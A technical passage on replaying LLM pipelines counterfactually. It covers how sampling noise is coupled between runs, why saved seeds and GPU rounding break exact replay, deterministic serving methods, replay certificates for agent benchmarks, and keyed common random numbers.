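For example, suppose prompt A gives tokens 1 and 2 equal chances, prompt B does the same for tokens 2 and 3, and prompt C for tokens 1 and 3. For every pair of prompts to agree half the time, A and B must give token 2 for exactly the same noise values, and the same must hold for B and C with token 3 and for A and C with token 1. A noise value that gives token 2 under A then also gives token 2 under B, so it cannot give token 3 under C and must give token 1. But then it must also give token 1 under A, which is a contradiction, so the three pairs cannot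 all agree half the time.

With Gumbel-max, any two of these prompts give the same output a third of the time instead of half. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that outputs sampled with Gumbel-max always match at least half as often as they would under a maximal coupling.

They then train a mechanism for a chosen set of comparisons. It first draws a hidden cluster, independently of the token probabilities. Each cluster has its own version of the token distribution, and a constraint makes the versions average to the right probabilities. The mechanism then applies Gumbel-max to the drawn cluster's version. Reusing all the noise keeps the cluster the same after a change, and training adjusts the clusters to reduce some measure of error.

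One test gave each outcome a numerical reward and measured the variance of the difference in reward between two linked draws, where lower is better. When the reward rose steadily along the list of outcomes, the variance was 14.02 for Gumbel-max, 8.76 for the learned mechanism and 8.14 for the one-number sampler, which is the lowest possible. When the reward went up and down along the list, the variance was 0.91 for the one-number sampler, 0.83 for independent draws, 0.50 for Gumbel-max and 0.21 for the learned mechanism. The learned mechanism also had the lowest variance in a simulation of sepsis treatment.

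With lower variance, researchers need fewer samples to estimate an average effect, which is the same under every valid coupling. Lower variance is not evidence about what would have happened in a single run. Lorberbom and colleagues accept that no experiment could confirm their choice of mechanism, and say that this gives modellers freedom and responsibility.

### Are tokens the right level?

All of these samplers pick individual tokens, whose meaning can depend on the situation. Pona and colleagues give the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear in the woods. Option 1 is to face the bear, option 2 is to hide and option 3 is to run away, and the agent outputs "2". The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Gumbel-max makes "2" more likely because the agent chose it before, so hiding from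 the bear counts as evidence that the agent would have faced the lion.

Their method, abstract counterfactuals, adds a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious or courageous. It has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed category, using the situation and the category but not the tokens.
2. Use that noise to find the probability of each category in the new situation.
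3. Turn the categories back into actions. Within the new situation, the probability of action a given category y is P(y | a) × P(a) / P(y).

Pona and colleagues prove that averaging the result over the category's noise gives the agent's ordinary behaviour in the new situation. The method needs only samples from the model, so it works with hosted models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

The source of the category's noise is less clear. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of choose-your-own-adventure games used to test for unethical behaviour, annotations fix the category of every option, so the category has no randomness of its own once we know the action. If we apply the published formulas literally, we have nothing to infer in step 1, and the method returns the probabilities of a fresh run. But the observed category becomes more likely in the games that Pona and colleagues show, so their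 calculation presumably attaches noise to the category as a whole. A simple way to do this is to treat the category as a Gumbel-max draw from the categories' total probabilities in each situation.

Suppose that in the woods the agent would face the bear (option 1) with probability 0.2, hide (option 2) with probability 0.5 and run (option 3) with probability 0.3. In the jungle, it would hide (option 1) with probability 0.3, face the lion (option 2) with probability 0.4 and run (option 3) with probability 0.3. If the agent hid in the woods, token-level Gumbel-max raises the probability that it would have faced the lion from 0.4 to 0.8. Now group hiding and running together as caution, which has probability 0.8 in the woods and 0.6 in the jungle. Gumbel-max over these categories keeps a cautious agent cautious with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the probability of facing the lion falls to 0.25.

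### What depends on the choice of categories

Pona and colleagues compared the two methods on biographies and Reddit comments by how often the most likely category changed. They categorized the texts with the trained classifiers for profession and emotion, and also with GPT-4o mini, which read a sample of the texts, proposed topics and sorted the texts into them.

| Texts and categories | Model | Changed, token-level | Changed, abstract |
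|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, profession | GPT2-XL | 40% | 4% |
| Biographies, proposed topics | GPT2-XL | 38% | 12% |
| Comments, emotion | GPT2-XL | 32% | 2% |
| Comments, emotion | Llama 3.2 1B | 37% | 5% |
| Comments, proposed topics | GPT2-XL | 54% | 27% |
| Comments, proposed topics | Llama 3.2 1B | 67% | 41% |

These differences are large, but the test favours the abstract method because it measures the same category that the method is designed to preserve. A fairer test would hold the profession fixed and check whether other details, such as the person's employer or level of education, also stayed the same. Pona and colleagues report one measure that does not use the categories. Different counterfactuals of the same biography were more similar to each other under their method in about 80% of cases, but they could be similar to each other without resembling the original.

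The classifiers make mistakes too. In one example, the original biography describes a reporter. In the token-level counterfactual, she earned a law degree and is now managing editor of a weekly column. The classifier labels her an attorney, although a reader might say she still works in journalism. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the profession classifier reached 0.85 and the emotion classifier only 0.63.

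Preserving a category can also hide the effect under study. If steering a model from male to female biographies turns surgeons into nurses, an auditor looking for bias wants to see that change, and a method that keeps the profession fixed will mostly remove it. The same method is useful for changing the pronouns in a biography while keeping the profession.

We can see how much the choice matters by asking about the lion again with other categories. The probability of each action and the observed decision to hide from the bear stay the same.

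| Categories | Probability of facing the lion |
|---|---|
| Option number | 0.80 |
| One category for everything | 0.40 |
| Face, hide or run | 0.30 |
| Courageous or cautious | 0.25 |
| Hide or do anything else | 0.23 |

Each row gives the ordinary probability of 0.40 when averaged over everything the agent might have done in the woods, so we cannot use the consistency result to choose the categories. Pona and colleagues advise against using too few or too many, and leave the balance to expert judgment or to the program that proposes topics.

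The rows are also answers to different questions. If the program really draws option numbers with Gumbel-max, the probability that it would have faced the lion is 0.80, however odd that seems. The figure of 0.25 describes an agent with a lasting inclination towards caution. A person may have such an inclination, but the sampler's noise does not. Any tendency of the model to be cautious is already in its token probabilities.

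### What a coarse model must preserve

Categories are still useful, because few people want to reason about a pipeline one token at a time. A causal model with "search" and "memory" as the router's outputs is already a coarse one if the real router writes a sentence. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, express the basic requirement as an agreement between two routes. We can run the detailed model and translate its output into coarse terms, or translate its input and run the coarse model. Both routes should give the same distribution after any change that the coarse model covers:

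distribution of τ(Y) = distribution of Y_coarse

where Y is the detailed output and τ is the rule that assigns its category.

Even this can fail if later steps use details that the category leaves out. Suppose the router also writes a search query, and a precise query leads to a right answer 95% of the time and a vague one 70%. If 80% of its queries are precise, searches succeed 90% of the time, as in the coarse model. If the edited instruction also reduces the share of precise queries to 50%, searches succeed only 82.5% of the time, and the edited pipeline is right with probability 0.56, whereas the coarse model predicts 0.60. "Make the router search" does not specify the query, so it covers more than one intervention. Lorenz and Tull note that many detailed interventions typically correspond to one coarse intervention.

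Questions about a single run require more. The two models must agree for each value u of the detailed noise:

τ(Y(u)) = Y_coarse(v)

where v is the coarse noise computed from u. Lorenz and Tull treat counterfactual abstraction separately from the version for interventions. They also define a stricter notion, in which each mechanism of the coarse model, and not only its overall behaviour, has to match part of the detailed one.

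A coarse model can meet the requirement for distributions but fail the one for single runs, even when both levels use Gumbel-max. In the three-token case, suppose we merge tokens 2 and 3 into a category called "other". Token 1 has probability 0.5 before the change and 0.4 after it, and "other" has the rest. A Gumbel-max draw between the two categories has the right distributions, but it keeps token 1 with probability 0.8, while the real sampler keeps it with probability 0.769.

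The two levels disagree because the change also shifts the balance within "other", from 60% token 2 to 67% token 3. If the proportions within a merged category stay the same, its largest sum behaves like that of a single Gumbel-max token, and the two levels agree exactly. For the one-number sampler, merging works if the merged tokens are adjacent in the list. In the order 1, 2, 3, it gives the correct probability, 0.8. In the order 2, 1, 3, token 1 separates the merged tokens, and the correct probability is 0.6.

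Operators who have saved the noise can avoid these conditions by regenerating the text token by token, letting the later steps read the full text, and classifying only the final result. The single-run requirement then holds automatically, because the coarse answer is just a label for the detailed one.

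## Does rerunning with the same seed reproduce the original run?

A saved seed helps with a counterfactual only if the pipeline repeats its original run when nothing has changed. Suppose an operator edits the router's instruction, reruns the pipeline with the original seed, and gets a wrong answer where the first run gave a right one. If an unedited rerun would also have given a wrong answer, the edit may not have caused the error. Before replaying a run with a change, an operator should therefore replay it without one and check that the replay matches the original.

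For them to match, four things must be the same as in the original run:

- the sampler's draws, which are the random numbers that pick the tokens
- the model's numerical output, which is the set of probabilities at each token
- the state of the environment, such as files, databases and login sessions
- the position of every random stream, which is the number of values each generator has already produced

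A seed by itself determines only where one generator starts.

### How far a seed goes

A sampled token is a function of its inputs if those inputs include the state of the random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal extend this to whole replies by induction. If two identical copies of a model start from the same text and generator state, and their arithmetic is the same, they pick the same token. Both generators then advance by one draw, so the text and generator states still match, and the same argument applies to the next token.

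Rerunning with the same seed can give a different result if one run uses an extra random draw. Suppose the router pipeline's seed produces the numbers 0.55, 0.20 and 0.95. In the original run, the router uses 0.55 and searches, and the answering call uses 0.20 and is right. The rerun has the same seed, prompts and models, but a network timeout loses the router's first reply, so the program calls the router again. The second attempt uses 0.20 and the router still searches, but the answering call now gets 0.95 and is wrong.

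On a server, other users' requests can cause the same problem if they draw from the same generator. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that avoids this. The sampler is part of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, and it samples with Gumbel-max, adding Gumbel noise to the model's scores. It computes the noise from the seed with a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles its input into a random-looking number. If the scores are the same, the same seed and input always give the same token, whatever else the server is doing.

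### Why the same prompt can give different probabilities

At temperature zero, the sampler uses no random numbers, yet servers often give different replies to the same prompt. The underlying cause is rounding. Computers usually round each result to a fixed number of significant digits, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if we add the two 4s first, we get 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

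A language model's scores come from many long sums, which a GPU divides among its cores. The software for running language models almost never lets the order in which the cores finish decide the order of addition, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines. The company's engineers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same bits each time. The report rejects the common explanation that reruns differ because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish.

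What does affect the order is the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together:

1. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, because this makes better use of the GPU.
2. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself.
3. If the batch is small, some cores would have nothing to do. The software therefore splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores, and adds the partial results at the end.
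4. Splitting a sum changes the order of its additions, so the same request can get slightly different scores.

A calculation is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on how many other requests are in the batch. Much standard GPU software lacks this property. Even if a server always gives the same outputs for the same set of requests, users cannot see or control what other users send. In a structural causal model, server traffic would be another exogenous variable, which the seed does not fix.

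### How one flipped token changes the rest

Most rounding differences are too small to change a token, but some are not. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of the same question that diverge under greedy decoding. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead and continued from there.

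The model used BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 is almost exactly e^0.125, and 0.125 is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. This suggests that the two scores were one rounding step apart in the first run and almost equal in the second.

Thinking Machines tested how often this happens by asking a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The other differences began at later tokens.

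Once a rerun's text differs from the original, the two rarely match again. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but the next difference usually followed almost at once. The measure compares tokens by position, so one extra word makes everything after it count as different, even if the meaning stays the same. But a later step in a pipeline may use the exact text, and an exact replay fails if there is any difference.

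Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on 500 maths problems, using 12 set-ups that varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. In BF16, the model's replies to more than 90% of the problems were not identical across all the set-ups. On a smaller set of competition problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the set-ups, even though every run used greedy decoding.

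The problem persists when sampling at higher temperatures. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the token probabilities of four models while varying which other prompts shared the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably and by similar amounts, while those near 0 or 1 changed much less. These shifts affect greedy decoding only where the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, but when sampling with a saved random number, they can change the token chosen wherever the next token is uncertain.

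For example, suppose rounding moves the first option's probability from 0.600 to 0.603. With the one-number sampler, the token changes if u falls between those values, which happens 0.3% of the time. If the same shift occurs at each of 300 tokens, the probability that none of them changes is 0.997^300, or about 0.41. An operator who had saved every random number would still fail to reproduce the text about 59% of the time.

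### What exact arithmetic costs

One remedy is to use more digits. When Yuan and colleagues switched from BF16 to FP32, a 32-bit format, the share of maths problems with differing replies fell to 2.2%. FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It kept the share of differing replies below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Extra digits make ties and near-ties rarer, but the order of additions can still vary, so a few replies change.

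Thinking Machines instead rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, so that each sum follows the same order at any batch size. The hardest case was attention, the part of the model that combines information from all the earlier tokens. Standard kernels split the sum over these tokens into however many equal parts will keep the GPU's cores busy, for example four parts of 250 for 1,000 tokens. The new kernels fix the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always make three parts of 256 and one of 232.

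With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but the kernels are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with a better attention kernel. Replies are also guaranteed to match only on the same combination of hardware and software, because another GPU may add numbers in a different order.

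SGLang has a deterministic mode that uses kernels of this kind. Gond and colleagues found that it produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second across eight workloads. A single request for a reproducible reply can also slow down all the others in its batch. The server produced 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh needed a reproducible reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

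Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server write text in the usual way and checks it afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with its fast kernels, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. A second pass of the same model recomputes those tokens in a group of fixed size, so the additions always follow the same order. This pass is cheap because the tokens already exist and the GPU can process them all at once.
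3. If the tokens match, the server releases them to the user.
4. If one does not match, the server keeps the text before it, puts in the token from the second pass, discards everything after it and continues from there.

The second pass also replaces the intermediate results that the server stores for later tokens. Otherwise, a small rounding difference could remain after the check and change a later token.

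Only requests for reproducible text go through the check. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, within 3% of the ordinary rate. When every reply had to be reproducible, the server regenerated less than 3% of the tokens in seven of the eight workloads and at most 11% in the other. LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, where it was 6% slower. The prototype briefly pauses all requests during each check and cannot reuse stored results between turns of a conversation.

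None of these methods can reproduce a run that an ordinary server has already produced, because nobody recorded the batch sizes. Unaffected steps can reuse their logged outputs, but the affected steps still need exact arithmetic.

### Seeds on hosted services

Customers of a hosted model cannot choose its kernels or see its batches. Some commercial services accept a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these services may offer only best-effort determinism, because the provider can change the underlying systems. They cite OpenAI's 2023 documentation as an example.

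A hosted model may not reproduce its original reply even when a request specifies the same seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model at temperature 1. None of four repeated calls gave the original reply. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched, as did two complete runs of an agent. They reached the hosted model through an intermediary, which may have dropped the seed without notice. Four calls to one service are too few to generalize about hosted models, but they show that customers need to test the service they use.

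### Snapshots that match each other but not the run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's main experiment replaced the language model with a fixed script to test whether the rest of a pipeline would replay. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools. The script supplied the correct answers and retried any tool call that failed. Tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other.

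The researchers stopped runs partway through and saved a snapshot of the environment. They restored five copies and compared their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from everything in the snapshot. With tool failures switched off, all 144 checks passed. The comparison also detected all 45 errors that the researchers planted by changing one field at a time.

With failures switched on, copies with identical hashes behaved differently. In the first experiment, which used no seeds, the five copies differed from one another in 17 of 24 states at the 5% failure rate and 22 of 24 at the 20% rate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp then repeated the experiment with seeds. The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which each comparison showed a difference.

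| Comparison | 5% failure rate | 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating all the recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot, given the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored snapshots, given the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a snapshot restored with its stream position | 0 | 0 |

The environment used a random generator shared by the whole program to decide when tools failed, and the snapshot did not record how far that generator had advanced. If the live run had used 12 random numbers before the snapshot, for example, it would have continued with the 13th, while a copy restored with the same seed would have started again from the first. All five copies restarted the sequence this way, so they agreed with each other but did not reproduce the live run.

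The seed barely helped the restored copies match the live run. They differed from it in 38% of states at the lower failure rate and 83% at the higher one, compared with about 45% and 84% expected for two unrelated sequences of tool failures. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the random number generator's position and restored it with the snapshot, every difference disappeared.

The researchers chose which version of the seeded experiment to treat as the main one after seeing the results. This does not affect the conclusion, because the other version, which gave every state the same seed, had even more mismatches, in 18 of the 24 states in one case and all 24 in the other.

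The final score never differed in any condition, because the script kept retrying until it succeeded. A developer who compared only scores would have found no problem. The same mismatches could matter more in a real pipeline, where a language model might respond to a failed call by trying another tool or giving up, though Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this.

They ran into a different fault in AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated phone, email, music and payment apps. They restored its databases by copying the saved files back, but the program kept using older copies in its memory and gave no error. They noticed the fault only because they compared the databases again after restoring them.

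### Which parts of a run have to match?

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested replay on old records instead of new snapshots. GPT-4o had produced 147 runs in AppWorld, and they executed the recorded code from all 71 failed runs again, without calling any model. They replayed each failed run twice with the declared settings, including the seed, and twice more with the random generator also reset before every interaction with the apps.

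Under the strictest rule, a replay had to reproduce the printed text, the changes to the databases, and the benchmark's verdict and test counts. The table shows how many runs passed under this rule and two weaker ones. One long run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Text, databases and verdict | 42 | 68 |
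| Databases and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the gap of 26 runs came from logins. Each login produces a token, here a string that proves the user has logged in, and the program picks the token's expiry time at random. In 25 runs, the declared settings gave a different expiry time and so different printed text. All 41 runs with at most one login passed with both the declared settings and the resets. Of the 30 runs with two or more logins, 1 passed with the declared settings and 27 passed with the resets. The resets evidently came close to how the original program had handled its random number generator, though Liu and Lu do not claim to have reconstructed it.

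The strict rule is closer to what we need for working out what one run would have produced, because in a counterfactual replay a model continues the run and the printed text is part of its prompt. Even a different expiry time slightly changes the probabilities of every later token, and may change what the model does. When the code is fixed in advance, it is reasonable to call the rule too strict, since nobody cares about an expiry time.

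Even the strict rule can miss a difference in the state of the random generators. In one run with 20 logins, both replays passed every check, and their databases had the same contents. Liu and Lu then had each replay make the same extra request, for a password reset code. Both apps gave the same reply but stored different codes, because the two random generators were at different positions. Setting both generators to the same state before the request removed the difference.

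The same run had a second difference that the check on printed text could not detect. The original logs and the replay with resets contained a single login token, used throughout, while the other replay had created 20 different ones, but the program printed only the first. Liu and Lu added code that logged out with the latest token and then tried to change a playlist with the first one. The request failed when the two tokens were the same, because logging out had cancelled the token, and succeeded when they were different.

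Both cases matter for counterfactuals because a change can send a pipeline down a path the original run never took, and a replay that reproduces the recorded path may lack something only the new path uses. Liu and Lu chose these examples to show how a check can fail, so the examples are not evidence of how often checks fail. Liu and Lu found no mismatches in 12 runs from another benchmark, but that test was small and mostly covered file operations.

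Whether a rerun appears to match the original also depends on when the two are compared. AppWorld's grader changes which databases some parts of the program refer to. If Liu and Lu had exported the databases after grading, the number of runs passing the strict rule would have fallen from 42 to 35 with the declared settings, and from 68 to 58 with the resets. In the ten affected runs with resets, exporting from the original records fixed the comparison, so the replay had been sound.

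### Exact replay and equal distributions

Some questions about a pipeline don't require its random draws to match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish exact replay, where the continuation is identical bit for bit, from equality of distributions, where the restored and original pipelines produce each output with the same probability when the random draws are new.

A faithfully restored pipeline can match the original's output distribution and still look unreliable from run to run. The unedited router pipeline is right 66% of the time, so two fresh runs are both right or both wrong with probability 0.66² + 0.34², or about 0.55. If a company restores the pipeline perfectly but draws new noise, one of the two runs, original or replay, will be right and the other wrong in about 45% of cases. This is not a reason to reject the restoration if the company only wants to measure average accuracy.

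It is a mistake to treat exact replays as independent samples. The five seeded copies in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment always agreed, but they count as only one observation. Estimating the distribution of outcomes from a restored state requires independent random draws for each copy.

The two goals also need different tests. Exact replay can fail on a single mismatch, so the natural measure is the share of replays that match their originals. To test whether the distributions are equal, researchers must run both versions many times and show that the difference is smaller than a margin they set in advance. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small experiment can miss even a large one. A thousand runs of each version of the router pipeline, with a standard error of about two points, could be just enough to show that their accuracies are within five points of each other,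 but not within two.

### What a replay certificate should state

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by replaying it should publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference. None of the earlier methods they reviewed for finding the causes of agent failures reported one. Taken together with Liu and Lu's advice, a useful certificate would state:

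- whether the question needs exact replay or only equal distributions, and what rate or margin the researchers set beforehand
- which outputs and stored data they compared, and whether they did so before or after grading
- what they compared the restored run with, which should be the live run or a state rebuilt from the recorded steps, and not another restored copy
- which random streams they restored, and which model service and hardware they used
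- how many replays they attempted, including those that crashed or ran out of time
- whether the comparison catches errors planted on purpose
- what kinds of continuation the replay is meant to support

The number of attempts matters even when every replay matches. If 24 randomly chosen replays all match, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% limit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp picked their 24 states to cover a range of settings rather than at random, so they do not claim that this limit applies to other states.

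Suppose a company reports that it replayed 500 unedited runs of the router pipeline on its own server with the saved noise. The router's choice and the full answer matched in 497 runs, and the other three timed out. This would be good evidence that the company can replay runs that use the original instruction. But the edited instruction may lead the router to answer from memory where the original run searched, so the certificate should also cover runs that answered from memory.

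## After a change, which random draws should two runs share, and what does sharing gain?

Suppose a pipeline has a planner, which writes a short plan for helping a customer, and a triage step, which reads only the customer's message and labels it "urgent" or "routine". Both steps take random numbers from one stream, one per token. In the original run, the planner writes 12 tokens, so the triage step uses the 13th number. Someone then edits the planner's prompt and reruns the pipeline with the same seed. The new plan has 13 tokens, so the triage step uses the 14th number.

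The triage step doesn't take the plan as input, so its input is the same in both runs. It outputs "urgent" whenever its random number is below 0.7. If the 13th number is 0.62 and the 14th is 0.81, the label changes from "urgent" to "routine". Whenever the plan's length changes, the triage step uses a different, independent random number, and the label differs from the original with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. An operator who compared the two runs would wrongly blame the new prompt.

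A retried call can shift the random numbers in the same way. Because the edit causes this shift, it can happen even if the pipeline reproduces an unchanged run exactly.

### How a shared stream creates a false cause

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same problem in computer models of epidemics. In their example, a program draws a random number for each person in a list to decide whether they catch a disease and, if they do, draws another to set their incubation time. If a vaccine protects the first person, the program no longer draws that person's incubation time, so the second person gets the second number in the stream instead of the third. This can change whether the second person falls ill, even though the model contains no contact between the two.

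They write the position of the second person's number as

K₂ = 2 + I₁

where I₁ is 1 if the first person is infected and 0 otherwise. In our pipeline, the position of the triage step's number is L + 1, where L is the number of tokens in the plan. The shared stream therefore adds a causal path from the plan to the label that nobody intended. The rerun does show what this exact program would have done with this seed. But that is the literal reading of the program, which Beckers thinks is rarely the one we want.

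The triage step outputs "urgent" 70% of the time with either prompt, so each version of the pipeline still has the right output distribution, and only the pairing of runs is wrong.

Buffalo and colleagues suggest a placebo test. For a pipeline, we could add a step that draws a random number and discards it. If anything else in the output changes, the program has assigned its random numbers to different steps than before. If nothing changes, the assignment may still shift with other inputs.

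An older remedy is to give each component its own stream of random numbers, so that the length of the plan would not affect which numbers the triage step draws. But many pipelines call the same component several times in a loop, and a longer first draft would still shift the random numbers for the second.

### Giving each draw a name

Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the name of the event that needs it, such as the choice of one particular token. They call this name an event key. The computation uses a counter-based generator, a function that scrambles its inputs into a random-looking number and keeps no record of earlier calls. The 27th token of a model call in the third round of a loop could use

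u = g(seed, "draft", round 3, attempt 1, token 27)

The function g returns the same number for the same inputs, no matter how many numbers the program has already drawn, so the number doesn't change if the second round's draft gains ten tokens. With Gumbel-max, the key also needs an entry for each vocabulary token, because every candidate has its own noise.

The method adds little computing time. Buffalo and colleagues cite a comparison in which one counter-based generator, Threefry, was about 5% faster than a widely used ordinary generator, and another, Philox, was about half as fast. Computing complicated keys also takes some extra time.

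Their advice on designing keys carries over to pipelines:

- Different draws need different keys. Without the round and attempt numbers, a second attempt at the same prompt would repeat the first answer word for word.
- A key should leave out anything that the change may affect without altering which event it is, such as the number of tokens the pipeline has written so far. Including this number would bring back the original problem.
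- Names should not come from a global counter. If an agent starts helper agents, each helper's name can combine its parent's name with its place among that parent's helpers.

Keys also cover calls that only one of the runs makes. If the original loop stopped after three rounds and the changed one continues to a fourth, the seed already determines the noise for round four, even though the original run never used it. With an ordinary generator, an operator can instead save the generator's state at the start of each call under that call's key. Calls that the original run never made have no saved state and need new noise, so the counterfactual may again be a distribution instead of a single output.

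### What counts as the same draw?

A key also determines what a counterfactual question means. In the router pipeline with the one-number sampler, the keys "router, call 1" and "answer, call 1" give the earlier probability of 0.889 that the observed run would have been right with the edited instruction. If we add the full text of each call's input to its key, only calls whose input changed get new noise, and the probability becomes 0.65, the same as under Beckers's rule.

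The advice to keep changed quantities out of the key favours the first option but does not prove the second wrong. Buffalo and colleagues accept that a range of keys is possible. With a simple key, we assume that many events are the same in both runs, while a sufficiently detailed key makes the runs almost independent.

Buffalo and colleagues' main example is a patient who may catch an infection from the health worker at a clinic appointment. Under a new policy, a different worker takes the appointment. A key made from the patient and the appointment gives the patient the same random number whichever worker attends. A key made from the patient and the worker gives a different number when the worker changes. With the second key, we can't say whether the policy caused this patient's infection, although we can still average over many patients. The first key is reasonable if the model already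 includes every relevant difference between the workers. Buffalo and colleagues say that software cannot choose the key automatically, because the choice is an assumption about which events are the same.

A pipeline that grades retrieved documents has the same problem. Suppose the grader receives one document at a time, and an edited search query moves a refund policy from third place to second. If the key uses the document's rank, the refund policy gets the noise used to grade another document in the original run, so its grade may change even though the grader's input is the same. A key that uses the document's identity keeps the grade the same, so it is better if we want steps with unchanged inputs to keep their outputs. The choice is less clear for a document that appears only in the new run, which gets the noise of the document it replaced if the key uses rank and new noise if the key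 uses identity.

### Inserted words and extra calls

Keys work best when both runs have the same events. When one text has an extra word, no way of matching its tokens to the original is neutral. Suppose the original reply was "Your order has shipped." and the new one begins "Your order has already". If we match tokens by position, "already" gets the noise that helped select "shipped". The next position gets the noise for the full stop, which under Gumbel-max may favour a full stop one word too early.

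The program needs the noise before it chooses a token, so it can't identify "already" as an insertion in time to save the noise for "shipped" for the next token, even though we might prefer that matching. It could check the text after each token and adjust the matching, but the noise for later tokens would then depend on what the changed model had just written. Restarting the count at each sentence would limit the misalignment to one sentence, unless the new reply also has an extra sentence.

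Text that a person inserts is easier to handle. In the equation that Chatzi and colleagues use, a replacement passage can have any length, and the model continues with the noise that originally followed the replaced passage. This works because the person knows where the replacement ends. The equation doesn't cover words that the model adds later.

Extra calls raise the same difficulty. Suppose a pipeline drafts and criticizes an answer until the critic approves, then calls the model once more to write the final version. The original run took two rounds and the changed run takes three. The final call has different noise in the two runs if the key numbers all the calls in order, but the same noise if the key is "final version". Both keys are coherent, and they can give different answers about what the customer would have received. Drawing new noise after the first extra call is no more neutral,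 because it assumes that the observed run provides no evidence about what follows. Anyone who reports a counterfactual output should therefore state which key they used.

### Replaying one run or comparing two versions

So far, the aim has been to find out what one observed run would have produced. Developers also share noise so that they need fewer runs to measure the average difference between two versions of a pipeline. They run both versions with the same newly drawn noise, record the difference, and repeat with new noise each time. Neither run has to come from production.

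Confusing the two can make a bad edit look useful. Suppose an operator takes 100 wrong answers from the original router pipeline, all to the same question, and reruns each with the edited instruction and new noise. About 60 of the new answers will be right, even though the edit lowers accuracy from 66% to 60%. Rerunning the original pipeline with new noise would have fixed about 66. If the operator instead reuses each run's original noise, and the pipeline uses the one-number sampler with a fixed order, none of the 100 answers will become right.

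Reusing the noise gives the correct answer about those 100 runs, but they are a selected group. To measure the average effect of the edit, the operator needs pairs of runs with new noise, chosen without regard to their outcomes.

### When sharing noise saves runs

Simulation researchers call the technique common random numbers. Let A be the score of one version and B the score of the other. The variance of the difference is

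Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two scores tend to be high or low together, and zero if they are independent. Sharing noise does not change the average of A − B, but it makes the estimate of that average more precise if the resulting covariance is positive, and less precise if the covariance is negative.

In the router pipeline, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The variances of the scores are 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224 and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240. The table compares independent runs with two samplers that share noise.

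| How the two versions are linked | Pairs with different scores | Covariance | Variance of the difference | Standard error after 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 47% | 0 | 0.464 | 2.2 points |
| Shared noise, fixed order | 6% | 0.204 | 0.056 | 0.8 points |
| Shared noise, opposed choices | 72% | −0.126 | 0.716 | 2.7 points |

In the last row, the router searches when u is 0.5 or above under the edited instruction, and the answering call lists its more probable option first. All three methods estimate the same six-point drop. Sharing noise gives the same precision as independent runs with about one-eighth as many pairs when the order is fixed, but takes about one and a half times as many when the choices are opposed.

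Even with a suitable sampler, misaligned streams can lose the benefit of sharing random numbers. Buffalo and colleagues point out that the covariance between the two runs may fall to zero or become negative once they use the same random numbers for different events.

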